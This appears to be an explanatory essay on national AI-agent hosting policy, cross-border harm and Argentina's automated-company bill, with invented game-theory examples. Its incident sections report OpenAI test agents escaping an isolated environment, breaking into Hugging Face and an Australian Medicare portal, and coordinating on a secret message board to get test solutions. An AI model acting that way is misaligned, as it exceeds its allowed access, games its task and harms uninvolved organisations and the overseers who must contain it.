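# When the best AI policy for one country harms the rest, and the case for a minimum of global coordination

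## What it means for a country to host AI agents, and how harm crosses borders

A country hosts AI agents when it gives them, or the companies that run them, a legal home, computing capacity or both. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on outside systems, with little or no human approval of each step. A system that searches for flights, pays for one and later requests a refund while its owner is asleep is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a letter to an airline is not.

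A country that hosts AI agents can gain tax revenue, investment and some influence over a growing industry, and its laws shape how carefully the companies behind the agents must work. The people those agents could harm live mostly in other countries, because an agent can act on a computer on another continent as easily as on one next door. Economists call such harm an externality, which is any harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example, because the owner decides how much to burn and the people downwind breathe the smoke.

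*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats autonomy as one of the main differences between today's agents and older, more specialised software. According to the paper, autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so a person often cannot supervise them as they act. Safeguards therefore have to be in place beforehand, and if they fail, the people responsible may find out only later, from the records.

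### The places one agent can involve

Hosting has two parts, a legal home and computing capacity, and a company can have the first in one country and rent the second in another. A legal home is a body of law under which a company can register, sign contracts, own things and answer for itself in court. Argentina's government hopes to offer one to AI companies through a company-law bill. Providing a legal home requires a registry, courts and some credibility, while providing computing capacity requires buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity.

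A single AI agent can involve several countries. Suppose a laboratory in California trains a model. A company registered in Buenos Aires builds an agent on it, rents servers in Norway and sells the service to a trader in Singapore, and the agent then damages the records of a hospital in Portugal. Five governments are connected to the same event, and each has some power over a different part of it.

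| Place | What the government there can do | What lies beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer built the model | Set rules for testing, security and reporting while the company trains the model and tries it out | Copies of the model that others already hold abroad |
| Where the operator is incorporated | Grant or withdraw legal status, set liability and tax, demand accounts | An operator that registers somewhere else |
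| Where the servers stand | Inspect the site, require the owner to keep logs, switch the machines off | Work that the operator moves to rented machines abroad |
| Where the user sits | Hold the user responsible, restrict or ban the service | What the agent does on foreign systems |
| Where the harm lands | Repair and defend its own systems, investigate, ask for help | The developer's records, and the agent itself |

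The government in the last row, where the harm lands, has the most reason to act but the weakest tools. It also has the least choice about its position. A country can refuse to register AI companies or build data centres, but it cannot avoid being exposed to harm unless it cuts itself off from the internet.

Governments higher up the table have so far used only some of their powers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

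Harm can also cross a border without any break-in. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to trade with one another in markets connected to the ordinary economy, and they warn that a crisis in those markets could set off one in the wider economy. They cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many researchers attribute to automated trading. They argue that the openness of the agents' markets to everyone else's results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it. This is reasoning by analogy about markets that hardly exist yet. There is firmer evidence about agents that get into other people's computers, from two incidents in the summer of 2026.

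### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents reached the public internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks, and gained access to parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to complete the test.

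Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI made the connection partly by accident. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

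OpenAI had earlier warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted it to odd behaviour by agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The company now concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

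Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had requested the analysis and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack and the secret message board the agents used to work together. It leaves out the alert of 27 June and the discovery on 19 and 20 July, so the public relies largely on OpenAI's own account of what it knew and when.

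Judged by where the companies are based, nothing in this case crossed a border. OpenAI is American, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes Hugging Face as a US technology firm too. That put the victim's government in a strong position, at least in principle. American investigators can seek evidence from both companies, an American court can hear a claim by one against the other, and Congress can change the rules for both. The case still shows an externality between companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, while Hugging Face had to clean up an intrusion. OpenAI did bear some of the harm, since the agents also compromised part of its own research network.

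### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The other incident happened about three weeks earlier, came to light two months later, and did cross a border. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, keeps a separate website of Medicare statistics, mostly for researchers. In June OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine, again as an internal test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics website and retrieved both public and non-public material.

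The non-public part included aggregate statistics, internal file names and portions of the site's program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". How the portal became the target matters more for other countries. According to the published account, no person chose it, and the agent turned to it after failing to get access elsewhere.

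A minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates, in Australian time:

- 19 June (18 June in the United States): the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August at the latest: OpenAI's security team records the incident, during a review of past tests.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox that takes security tips from the public.
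- 11 September: agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms the weakness, takes the portal offline and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

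The email came 83 days after the intrusion. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion either. A legal duty to report could have shortened only the remaining 29, because a company cannot report what it has not found. The nine days after the email were Australia's own delay. Hugging Face had noticed its intruder within days, while Services Australia had noticed nothing in almost three months. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

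The Australian government could fix the weakness, search its logs and take the site down, as any website owner could, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation for anything more. The Signals Directorate helped to arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco, scheduled for five days later. The official in charge of security at Services Australia texted someone in the responsible minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent, which meant negotiating with the company rather than instructing it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether existing law suited such cases. When a parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and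 sent Kwon, who apologised.

### What Australia has found since October

The committee learned that the problem was wider than ministers had first thought. In September Marles had described the agent's contact with three other government websites as entirely normal. At the October hearing OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents took actions that nobody intended. OpenAI was paying for part of the clean-up, spending more than US$500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of records for such cases. But only the developer holds those records, so an affected government cannot run the search itself.

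Live monitoring seems to help. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and this let it alert the state of New South Wales to a further intrusion within 48 hours. This is only one case, by the company's own account, and it happened under national scrutiny.

The government ran a separate "rapid review" and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It published the recommendations but withheld the findings, so there is still no official public account of what went wrong. Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The recommendation is softer. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a specialist news blog, quotes it as advice to "consider mandatory,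 time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties, and a bill for parliament in 2027. Until then, the companies decide whether to notify. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Such a duty would require companies to report to the government, and requiring governments to warn one another would be a further step.

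Nobody has faced legal consequences. The federal police told the committee that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, reports that the agent broke no current law. The government has published no such finding, and Marles had said in September that the incident raised the question of whether the agent had broken the law. The review recommended that officials consider options for a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, which suggests that the reviewers saw at least a gap in the law.

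The damage in Australia was small, and neither incident involved a country that had used light rules to attract an AI company, so the incidents are not evidence that light rules make such events more common. They do show that an agent in one country can take unauthorised actions in another without anyone having chosen the target, and that the affected country may depend on a foreign company to learn of it. The test was useful to an American company, but Australian officials spent much of September dealing with the result, and Australian voters had no say in how the company ran the test.

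Each government answers to its own people. Why, then, should the policy that is best for one country be good for everyone?

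## Why the best choice for one country can be the worst for all: the argument with numbers

If a country received all the benefits of the AI agents it hosts and suffered all the harm, its best policy would also be the best for the world. But much of the harm can fall on people in other countries, and some of the host's gains may be business that another country has lost. The argument that national self-interest can leave every country worse off has four premises: the host keeps the gains, it bears only part of the harm, activity moves to countries with lighter rules, and nobody makes the host pay for the harm abroad.

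### The four premises

Governments expect hosting to bring tax revenue, wages and investment, but they may not get or keep all of it. Argentina's government wants the country to be "an attractive jurisdiction" for AI-run companies, yet CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that in July 2026 no company had tied any investment to the plan. Even when investment arrives, the public's share of the gain depends on how well the state collects it. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) measures this share as "effective public capture", the net revenue the public receives from AI through taxes, royalties, licence fees and publicly owned assets, divided by the income AI earns for the owners of capital. His calculations for the United States start from an assumed capture of roughly 15%. He also warns that profits can move abroad if tax and reporting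 rules are weak. The assumption that the host country gains is therefore safer for a country with data centres, which pay for local land, labour and electricity, than for one that offers only a legal home.

The claim that the host bears only part of the harm is better supported, and the Medicare break-in in Australia is a small example. Years earlier, in 2018, Erdélyi and Goldsmith had called for an international AI regulator because AI has externalities that cross borders, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Pollution follows the same pattern. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes an American state whose factories send smoke into the next one. The state keeps the jobs and the tax revenue but doesn't suffer all the harm, so too much smoke crosses the border.

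Whether activity moves towards lighter rules is more open to dispute. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies pick a location for its lighter rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the warning to criticise the belief behind it, that safety rules slow AI development prohibitively. A company that would benefit from lighter rules has a reason to issue such warnings, so the record of older industries such as shipping and banking is better evidence. A company can also change its place of registration much faster than it can move the resources it needs to train and run the most advanced models. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this work takes computing power, energy, water, data and talent on a scale that smaller rivals can't easily match.

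The last premise is that nobody makes the host country pay for the harm it does to others. Inside one country, a court can order a factory to compensate its neighbours, or the government can tax the smoke. Between countries, no authority does this unless governments have created one. The victims could instead pay the source to stop, which economists call Coasian bargaining. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001), a review of research on which level of government should control pollution, explains when such bargains are hard to reach. Two countries that pollute the same lake can each offer to cut their own pollution in return for the other's cuts. But a country upstream on a river gains nothing from cleaner water at the border, so it has little reason to act without compensation. Bargaining is harder still when AI agents cause the harm, because the victims may not know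 for months who harmed them.

### A test for the host and a test for the world

Suppose a government is considering light rules for the agents it hosts instead of strict ones. Four quantities matter, and the first three measure the difference between light rules and strict ones:

- V is the new value that light rules create, such as useful services that strict rules would have blocked and compliance costs that companies no longer pay.
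- D is diverted activity, the business a country gains only because it leaves another country.
- H is the expected harm, added up over all countries. It weights each possible harm by its probability.
- s is the home share of harm, the fraction of H that the host country itself bears.

The host gains from light rules if

V + D > sH

and the world gains only if

V > H.

D is missing from the world's test because one country gains from diverted activity exactly what the others lose. Public finance economists have long recognised the same distortion. Oates describes towns that can tax only business capital. When such a town considers raising its tax rate, it counts every firm that would leave as a loss, even though the firm would go on producing in the next town.

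If the host country receives the new value that light rules create, any light rules that are good for the world are also good for the host. The new value, V, is then larger than the total expected harm, H, and the host bears only part of that harm while also gaining business from abroad. Light rules benefit the host but not the world when V is smaller than H but still large enough to outweigh the host's share of the harm, less the business it gains. For example, if the expected harm is 100, the host bears 5% of it, and business worth 3 moves there from other countries, the host's net loss before counting new value is 2. The host therefore benefits if light rules create more than 2 of new value, while the world benefits only if they create more than 100.

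D and s distort the decision separately, and Revesz warns against confusing them. Competition for mobile firms might lead a state to accept dirty air for its own residents, which economists call a race to the bottom. He thinks this is a flawed general argument for central minimum standards. Spillovers are a separate problem that would exist even if no firm ever moved, and he regards them as a sound reason for central action where states can't bargain with each other. He gives the example of a state with clean air at home that encourages its factories to build tall chimneys near the border, so that only the neighbours breathe the smoke. Similarly, a country that hosts AI agents could forbid them to touch domestic hospitals and banks but set no rule for foreign ones, which would lower its home share of harm without making anyone abroad safer.

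D can also be negative. If customers trust companies from countries with good safeguards, a country that relaxes its rules loses business, so competition gives countries a reason to keep their safeguards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* cites Genschel and Plümper (1997) for the point that regulatory competition can make regulation stricter.

The test also doesn't establish that H is larger than V. Argentina's presidential office (Presidencia de la Nación) has published a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has criticized the country's plans. Its author thinks AI firms will probably be more risk-averse than humans, and notes that people also feared the steam engine before the Industrial Revolution multiplied world output. In the symbols used here, this view means that V is large and H is small. If that is right, light rules are good for everyone, and the host's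 interests don't conflict with the world's.

### Ten countries: an invented example

The figures in this example are invented to show the mechanism. It may help to think of them as billions of dollars a year.

Ten equal countries each earn 4 from hosting AI agents. Under light rules, the agents in each country cause expected harm of 20, spread evenly over all ten countries, so each country, including the host, bears 2. The countries could adopt a common floor, a minimum set of safeguards that every participating country requires and any may exceed. The floor costs each host 1 and cuts the expected harm from its agents from 20 to 2, or 0.2 for each country.

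A country that drops the floor while the other nine keep it attracts business worth 6 from them, or about 0.67 from each. A country that adopts the floor while the other nine have light rules loses business worth 2 to them.

| Situation | Income | Cost of floor | Harm from own agents | Harm from others' agents | Result per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten have light rules | 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 4 − 20 = −16 |
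| All ten keep the floor | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 4 − 1 − 2 = +1 |
| One drops the floor: that country | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 | 2 | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 10 − 3.8 = +6.2 |
| One drops the floor: each of the other nine | 4 − 0.67 = 3.33 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.6 | 3.33 − 4.8 = −1.47 |
| One adopts the floor alone: that country | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 2 − 19.2 = −17.2 |

The world total is 10 × −16 = −160 if every country has light rules, and 10 × 1 = +10 if every country adopts the floor. Each country gets 17 more with the floor, so all ten prefer it.

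Now one country considers dropping the floor. It would win 6 of business and save the 1 that the floor costs. Its agents would cause 18 more harm, but only a tenth of that, 1.8, would fall at home. Its result would improve by 7 − 1.8 = 5.2, from 1 to 6.2. World income would stay at 40, because the 6 would only move from other countries to this one. The other nine countries would still pay 1 each for the floor. Total harm would be 38, with 20 from the country that left and 9 × 2 = 18 from the rest. The world total would therefore fall from +10 to 40 − 9 − 38 = −7. In the symbols above, V is 1, D is 6, H is 18 and s is 10%, so dropping the floor passes the host's test (7 > 1.8) but fails the world's (1 > 18).

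If all countries start with light rules and one becomes careful alone, it loses 2 in business and pays 1 for the floor, but avoids only 1.8 of harm at home. Its result falls by 1.2, from −16 to −17.2. The world total rises by 17, from −160 to −143, and all of that improvement goes to the other nine countries.

So each country does better with light rules whatever the others do, but all of them do worse when they all choose light rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, lists five conditions for this kind of failure. There are several independent actors, each can make a choice that harms the rest, that choice is better for the actor who makes it, joint restraint is better for all, and agreements are hard to enforce. The example is built to meet the first four conditions, and it meets the fifth because of the premise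 that nobody makes the host pay.

When one country abandons the floor, the other nine together go from +9 to −13.2, a loss of 22.2, while that country gains 5.2. In principle, the nine could pay it 10 to come back, and all ten would be better off. But each of the nine would then have a reason to threaten to leave too.

The example also leaves out the drawbacks of reaching an agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions long negotiations, limits on sovereignty and less room for governments to experiment. Moving from light rules to the floor is worth 170 to the ten countries, so these drawbacks would have to exceed 170 to change the result. They could easily outweigh the benefit of a safeguard that prevents little harm.

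Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same kind of gap between private and common interests in a model of AI laboratories. Each laboratory gains from finishing earlier but considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's illustrative figures, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 4.1%. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than the common rule. The 75% is a scenario that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a catastrophe also destroys whatever the laboratory that caused it had hoped to win, which is not true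 of most harm from hosted agents.

Gan also asks how much of the difference in the probability of catastrophe comes from the contest for customers and how much from the danger to others, which is close to asking whether D or s matters more. He removes the two from the model in both possible orders and averages the results. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if he assumes that full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

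In the ten-country example, whether a country gains from dropping the floor depends on whether business moves in response. If no business moved, the country would save 1 but suffer 1.8 more harm at home, so it would keep the floor. For the same reason, it would adopt the floor even if no other country did. Evidence on whether companies move is therefore very important for countries that bear a tenth of the harm they cause, and less important for countries that bear a much smaller share.

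### How the home share changes the result

The ten countries are equal and the harm spreads evenly, so each country's home share is 10%. The result changes if more of the harm stays in the host country.

A country that drops the floor gains 7 and raises total harm by 18. It bears 18s of that harm, so it is better off only if s is below 7 ÷ 18, or about 39%. A country that adopts the floor alone gives up 3 and reduces total harm by 18, so it is better off only if s is above 3 ÷ 18, or about 17%.

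| Home share of harm | With the floor everywhere, one country | With light rules everywhere, one country | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | gains by dropping it | loses by adopting it alone | Light rules everywhere |
| Between about 17% and 39% | gains by dropping it | gains by adopting it alone | Careful countries and havens side by side |
| Above about 39% | loses by dropping it | gains by adopting it alone | The floor everywhere, without an agreement |

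In the middle range, a situation where every country keeps the floor, or every country drops it, doesn't last. Some countries become AI havens, which attract AI activity by offering lighter rules, liability or taxes than others, while the rest still gain more by staying careful. The number of havens depends on how fast the reward shrinks as more countries compete for the same business. In the example, the first country to drop the floor attracts business worth 6. The tenth, after nine others have dropped it, regains only the 2 it had been losing. If the reward falls in even steps between those two figures, a home share of 25% produces six havens and a share of 35% produces two. Two havens lower the world total from +10 to −24, since each adds 18 of harm and saves 1.

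These thresholds depend on a simplification: the harm from a haven's agents stays at 20 even when the haven attracts more business. Suppose instead that harm grows in proportion to the business a country hosts. A haven that goes from 4 to 10 of business then causes harm of 50, and the picture changes:

- At a home share of 10%, a country still gains by dropping the floor, but its result is 3.5 instead of 6.2. The world total falls to −34 instead of −7.
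- Dropping the floor stops paying above about 15%, and adopting it alone starts to pay above about 20%.
- Between 15% and 20%, a country does best by doing what the others do. If all have the floor nobody leaves, and if all have light rules nobody moves first.

That last case is much easier for diplomacy than a prisoner's dilemma, because countries would only need help making the change together and would then have no reason to reverse it. Which version is more accurate depends on the harm. Agents that commit many small frauds probably do damage in proportion to their number, while a single agent that escapes control could cause a disaster in a country with very little AI business.

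Nobody has measured home shares for AI agents. If harm fell equally on the world's roughly 195 countries, each would bear about 0.5% of the harm it caused. A country in the original example would then gain from dropping the floor even if that attracted no business, because it would save 1 and suffer only 0.09 more harm. But the United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so if harm followed output, its home share would be in the middle range. Events like the Hugging Face break-in, which had an American company on each side, give a large country its own reasons to be careful.

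### When a country is too strict

The test so far assumes that the host receives all the new value. That is often wrong, because customers abroad benefit from a good service too. Let b be the fraction of the new value that stays in the host country. The host then gains from light rules if

bV + D > sH.

If there is no diverted activity and b equals s, the host's test gives the same answer as the world's. A country that receives 10% of the benefits and 10% of the harm will decide correctly, even though 90% of both goes abroad. So cross-border harm doesn't by itself produce bad policy. The problem arises when a larger share of the harm than of the benefits goes abroad, or when the country can take business from others.

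The opposite imbalance makes a country too strict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government is deciding whether to let AI agents run medical experiments in its hospitals. The discoveries would be worth 30 to patients around the world, and the expected harm is 20, so the world would gain 10. But the country's own patients would get only 10% of the benefit, while 25% of the harm would fall there because it hosts the experiments. The government compares a benefit of 3 with a harm of 5 and refuses.

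Economists have described this error for decades. Oates expects local governments left to themselves to do too little research on pollution, because each ignores the benefits to people elsewhere. The usual remedy is to subsidise the activity that helps outsiders.

Competition for business can also correct the error when most of the benefit goes abroad. If the medical experiments would attract business worth 3 from other countries, the government would compare 3 + 3 with 5 and approve them, and the world would get its gain of 10. This is one of the better arguments for letting countries compete, because an excessively cautious country loses business to a less cautious one and has to reconsider. The argument fails when most of the harm goes abroad.

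### When economists expect competition to work

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) is the classic defence of competition between jurisdictions, in this case towns. Governments struggle to find out which public services people want, because everyone has a reason to understate their wishes and let others pay. Tiebout argued that people reveal their wishes when they move. Families that care about schools settle in towns with good schools and higher taxes, while others go somewhere cheaper. With enough towns to choose from, local services come to match what residents want.

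For this to work, Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. They must not depend on a local job, so he imagined that everyone lived on dividends. He also assumed that each town has an ideal size and tries to reach it. His fifth assumption, that the services of one town neither help nor harm people in another, matters most here. He noted that it fails when a town benefits from its neighbour's spraying against Dutch elm disease, or suffers from its neighbour's poor law enforcement. Where such effects are important enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated", citing the state police and the FBI as examples. Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, concluded that this kind of competition between towns is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions.

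Tiebout wrote about residents, while *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) covers competition for business, which is closer to hosting AI agents. In its model, each local government sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Looser limits attract capital, which raises wages, but the workers who earn them also breathe dirtier air. If the workers in each place are alike and the majority decides, they will set the tax at zero and tighten the pollution limit until slightly cleaner air would cost them more in wages than it is worth to them. These choices are also the best for society as a whole.

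In a later version of the model, which Oates sets out in his review, firms pay a tax that exactly covers the public services they use and the pollution they are allowed to emit. Diverted activity then has no net value to the host at the margin, so the host has no reason to attract another firm with lax rules. The home share of harm in this version is 100%.

If a government taxes capital at more than that rate, every firm that arrives brings a surplus, so the government can gain by relaxing its standards to attract firms. If workers differ from one another, the majority's choice can also differ from what is best for everyone. Oates adds that the governments must be too small to influence the market for capital and must not try to outmanoeuvre one another. The main conditions compare with the hosting of AI agents as follows.

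| Condition for efficient competition | Does it hold for hosting AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Harm stays within the jurisdiction | No. An agent can act on systems in any connected country |
| Taxes on a firm only cover what the firm costs the public | Mostly not. Governments want hosting because they hope to earn more than it costs them |
| Each government is too small to influence the market and doesn't play against its rivals | Partly. It may describe small countries that compete for company registrations, but not those with much of the world's computing capacity |
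| The people who live with the rules can compare places and move | No. The companies can move, but the people they may harm gain nothing by moving |
| Residents have the same interests | No. Owners and employees of AI companies gain more from hosting than other residents do |

The failure of the first condition is the most serious, because it makes the result fail even if all the others hold. A majority of well-informed, identical voters would still choose rules that are too light if most of the harm went abroad. The failure on mobility is also serious, because in Tiebout's account the loss of residents it has treated badly is what disciplines a badly run town. If an agent damages the hospital records of a patient in Portugal, that patient can't vote in the host country and can't move out of it because they don't live there, so if anyone leaves, it will be a company that dislikes the host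 country's safeguards.

None of this supports identical rules for everything. Oates reports a study of American drinking water, where nearly all the costs and benefits fall on local residents. It estimated that a uniform national standard cost households on the smallest water systems at least $650 a year more than the cleaner water was worth to them. He doubts that uniform standards are efficient even for pollution that crosses borders, since the right level of control differs from place to place. He cites simulations by List and Mason in which separate local standards did better than a uniform one when the jurisdictions differed greatly and initial pollution was not too high. A common floor for AI agents avoids part of this objection if it covers only harm that crosses borders and lets each country be stricter. It would still cost too much in places where hosted agents could do little damage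 abroad.

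## A test case: Argentina's plan to become a legal home for AI companies

Argentina's government wants the country to become a legal home for companies run by AI agents. In April 2026 Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told an investment conference that AI agents would account for 90% of GDP within ten years. El Cronista reported his hope that, with the right legal framework, Argentina would have 50 million people and 500 million AI agents, which would produce for the whole world but pay taxes in Argentina. If that happened, Argentina alone would collect the tax, but most of the people the agents could harm would live abroad.

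President Javier Milei presented the idea to foreign readers in a June article for the Financial Times. According to CNA, he described a new kind of company with no human staff, whose AI agents or robots would use their own judgment in unpredictable conditions, and declared Argentina "open for business". Several legal experts told CNA that Argentina would be the first country to create a legal category for companies run by AI. The bill, which the government had sent to Congress on 29 May, is more cautious than the article.

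### What the bill would allow

The Argentine government's bill, the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), would replace the country's 1972 company law. Very little of the bill concerns AI. Article 14 defines a "sociedad automatizada", or automated company, as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause to third parties. Article 14 doesn't require the company to test its agents, log their actions or buy insurance.

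The company would still need a human administrator, despite talk of "non-human corporations". Article 88 allows people or legal entities to fill the post, and under Article 92 a legal entity must appoint one human to do the job permanently. The administrators may let AI make decisions, but Article 102 keeps them responsible for setting up the system and supervising its results. Lawrence Cunningham, a specialist in corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told CNA that removing human agency entirely would be "too wild a first step".

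The rules on ownership are looser. Owners can be people or legal entities, and one single-owner company can own another, so the direct shareholder need not be a human. An AI system could not hold shares in its own name, however, because it is neither a person nor a legal entity.

If an agent did serious damage, the victim could try to recover money from three sources.

| Who might pay | Rule in the bill | What it means for the victim |
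|---|---|---|
| The company | It is liable with its own assets. Article 14 doesn't mention fault | The victim may not have to prove carelessness, but can't collect more than the company owns |
| The owners | They risk only the money they have committed. A court may go further if they used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights | The victim needs a court to make an exception, which the bill tells courts to do sparingly |
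| The administrators | They are liable for harm they cause deliberately or through negligence, but never without fault | The victim has to prove that a person failed to do their job |

The first source may contain very little. Under the bill's general rules, the owners can set the company's capital at any amount. An automated company may also have few other assets, since it needs no offices for staff and can rent its servers and AI model.

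A company with limited assets has less reason to prevent damage, as well as less money to pay for it afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company owns 1 million and its agent could do damage of 50 million. A safeguard costing 100,000 a year would reduce the yearly probability of the damage from 2% to 1%. It would prevent expected harm of 500,000 a year, five times its cost. But the company can't lose more than the 1 million it owns, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only 10,000 a year. A company that considers only its own money won't buy the safeguard unless it owns more than 10 million.

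Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. More generally, if a safeguard costs c and reduces the probability of harm by q, a company with assets A will buy it if

c < qA,

while the safeguard is worth having for everyone together if

c < qh,

where h is the size of the harm and is larger than A. The company acts as if it bore only the fraction A/h of the harm, here 2%. A host country that bears only a small share of the harm makes the same mistake when it sets its rules. The two errors reinforce each other, because a government has little reason to demand more capital from companies whose unpaid victims mostly live abroad.

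The human administrator might insist on the safeguard because their personal assets are at risk. But Article 101 protects administrators who make a business decision in good faith, with enough information and through a proper procedure. An administrator who considered the safeguard and rejected it as too expensive might well be protected.

This problem predates the bill. People can already form a British company with £1 of share capital, and Delaware sets no minimum capital for its limited liability companies. Someone harmed by an Argentine automated company would be in much the same position as someone harmed by a British or American company with equally little money.

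The bill has some practical advantages for a foreign victim, such as the Portuguese hospital whose records an agent damaged. If the hospital knows which company is responsible, it can look up the owners and administrators in public notices, send legal papers to the company's electronic address, and consult the company's register file for free. But the file contains no accounts, so the hospital can't tell from it whether the company has enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The word "Automatizada" in the company's name warns customers, but it doesn't warn the hospital, because the hospital never chose to deal with the company.

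### Harari's objections and Milei's reply

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian, criticised the plan soon after Milei's article appeared. Milei answered on 18 June in official communiqué 149, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), which restates Harari's objections before replying. The exchange ranges from Enron to Isaac Asimov, but its arguments are relevant here only if they deal with harm to people outside Argentina.

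Harari objects that nobody can send an AI to prison, so the threat of punishment may not restrain it. Milei says this contradicts Harari's other claim, that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. If so, Milei replies, an AI has more to lose than a human executive and should stay strictly within the law. But an AI that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also hide its losses or take a desperate gamble to recover them. It is also doubtful that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* includes an analysis of the bill by computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, who point out that AI systems can be copied and run in several places at once. One company could be bankrupt while the same model runs another.

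Milei adds that automated companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. How much those penalties would help a victim in Portugal depends on whether Argentine authorities would investigate a harm that no Argentine suffered.

Harari also expects AI to be particularly good at finding loopholes. Milei answers that humans look for loopholes too, that lawmakers can close them, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in an accounting scandal. This is a fair reply for Argentines, who can vote out a government that leaves a harmful loophole open, but a much weaker one for foreigners. If an automated company found a way to cheat only people abroad, Argentina's tax revenue might even rise, and the government would have less reason to change the law.

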